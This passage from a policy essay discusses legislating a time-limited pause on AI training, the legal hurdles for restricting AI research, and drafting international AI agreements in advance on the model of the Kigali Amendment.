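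A longer pause needs a stronger initial decision, which means a law. In *Governing AI R&D*, Mark and Scher (2025) support restricting dangerous AI but think, for legal reasons, that agencies would first need new legislation from Congress. They expect courts to accept a licensing system for releasing models. Secrecy rules for AI research would be much harder to defend, because the government would have to show that publication posed a direct, immediate and irreparable threat. A pause on training therefore has a better chance in court than a restriction on publishing research.

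The law should still have an end date. Two years would give researchers time to make progress on safety, and Congress could extend the pause if they hadn't. An end date would also prevent an open-ended pause like the one Senator Bernie Sanders's bill would allow.

### Agreements drafted in advance

Chatham House argues that governments should also negotiate "off-the-shelf" international agreements on AI now, to adopt quickly after a crisis. Its example is the Kigali Amendment of 2016, which phases down hydrofluorocarbons, gases used in refrigerators and air conditioners. Negotiators had a full draft years before there was enough political support, so they could move quickly once the support came.

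Such a draft needs settled core terms, including what it covers, what each country must do, and how others will check. It also needs optional parts that governments can adapt to the crisis they face. It should use existing institutions where possible. A draft agreement on pausing AI could define which training runs it covers and how inspectors would count chips. Governments can discuss such details more calmly before anyone has to sign.

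Other governments have to read a draft agreement to negotiate it, so hiding it from Congress would be harder to justify than hiding the presidential emergency action documents (PEADs). But as with the PEADs, frightened leaders will probably adopt whatever text is ready, including its mistakes. Chatham House suggests leaving the hardest questions, such as enforcement and limits on sovereignty, until governments decide whether to bring an agreement into force. That would make drafting easier, but those governments might then have to settle the questions in the middle of a crisis, so the first draft should at least include an end date.
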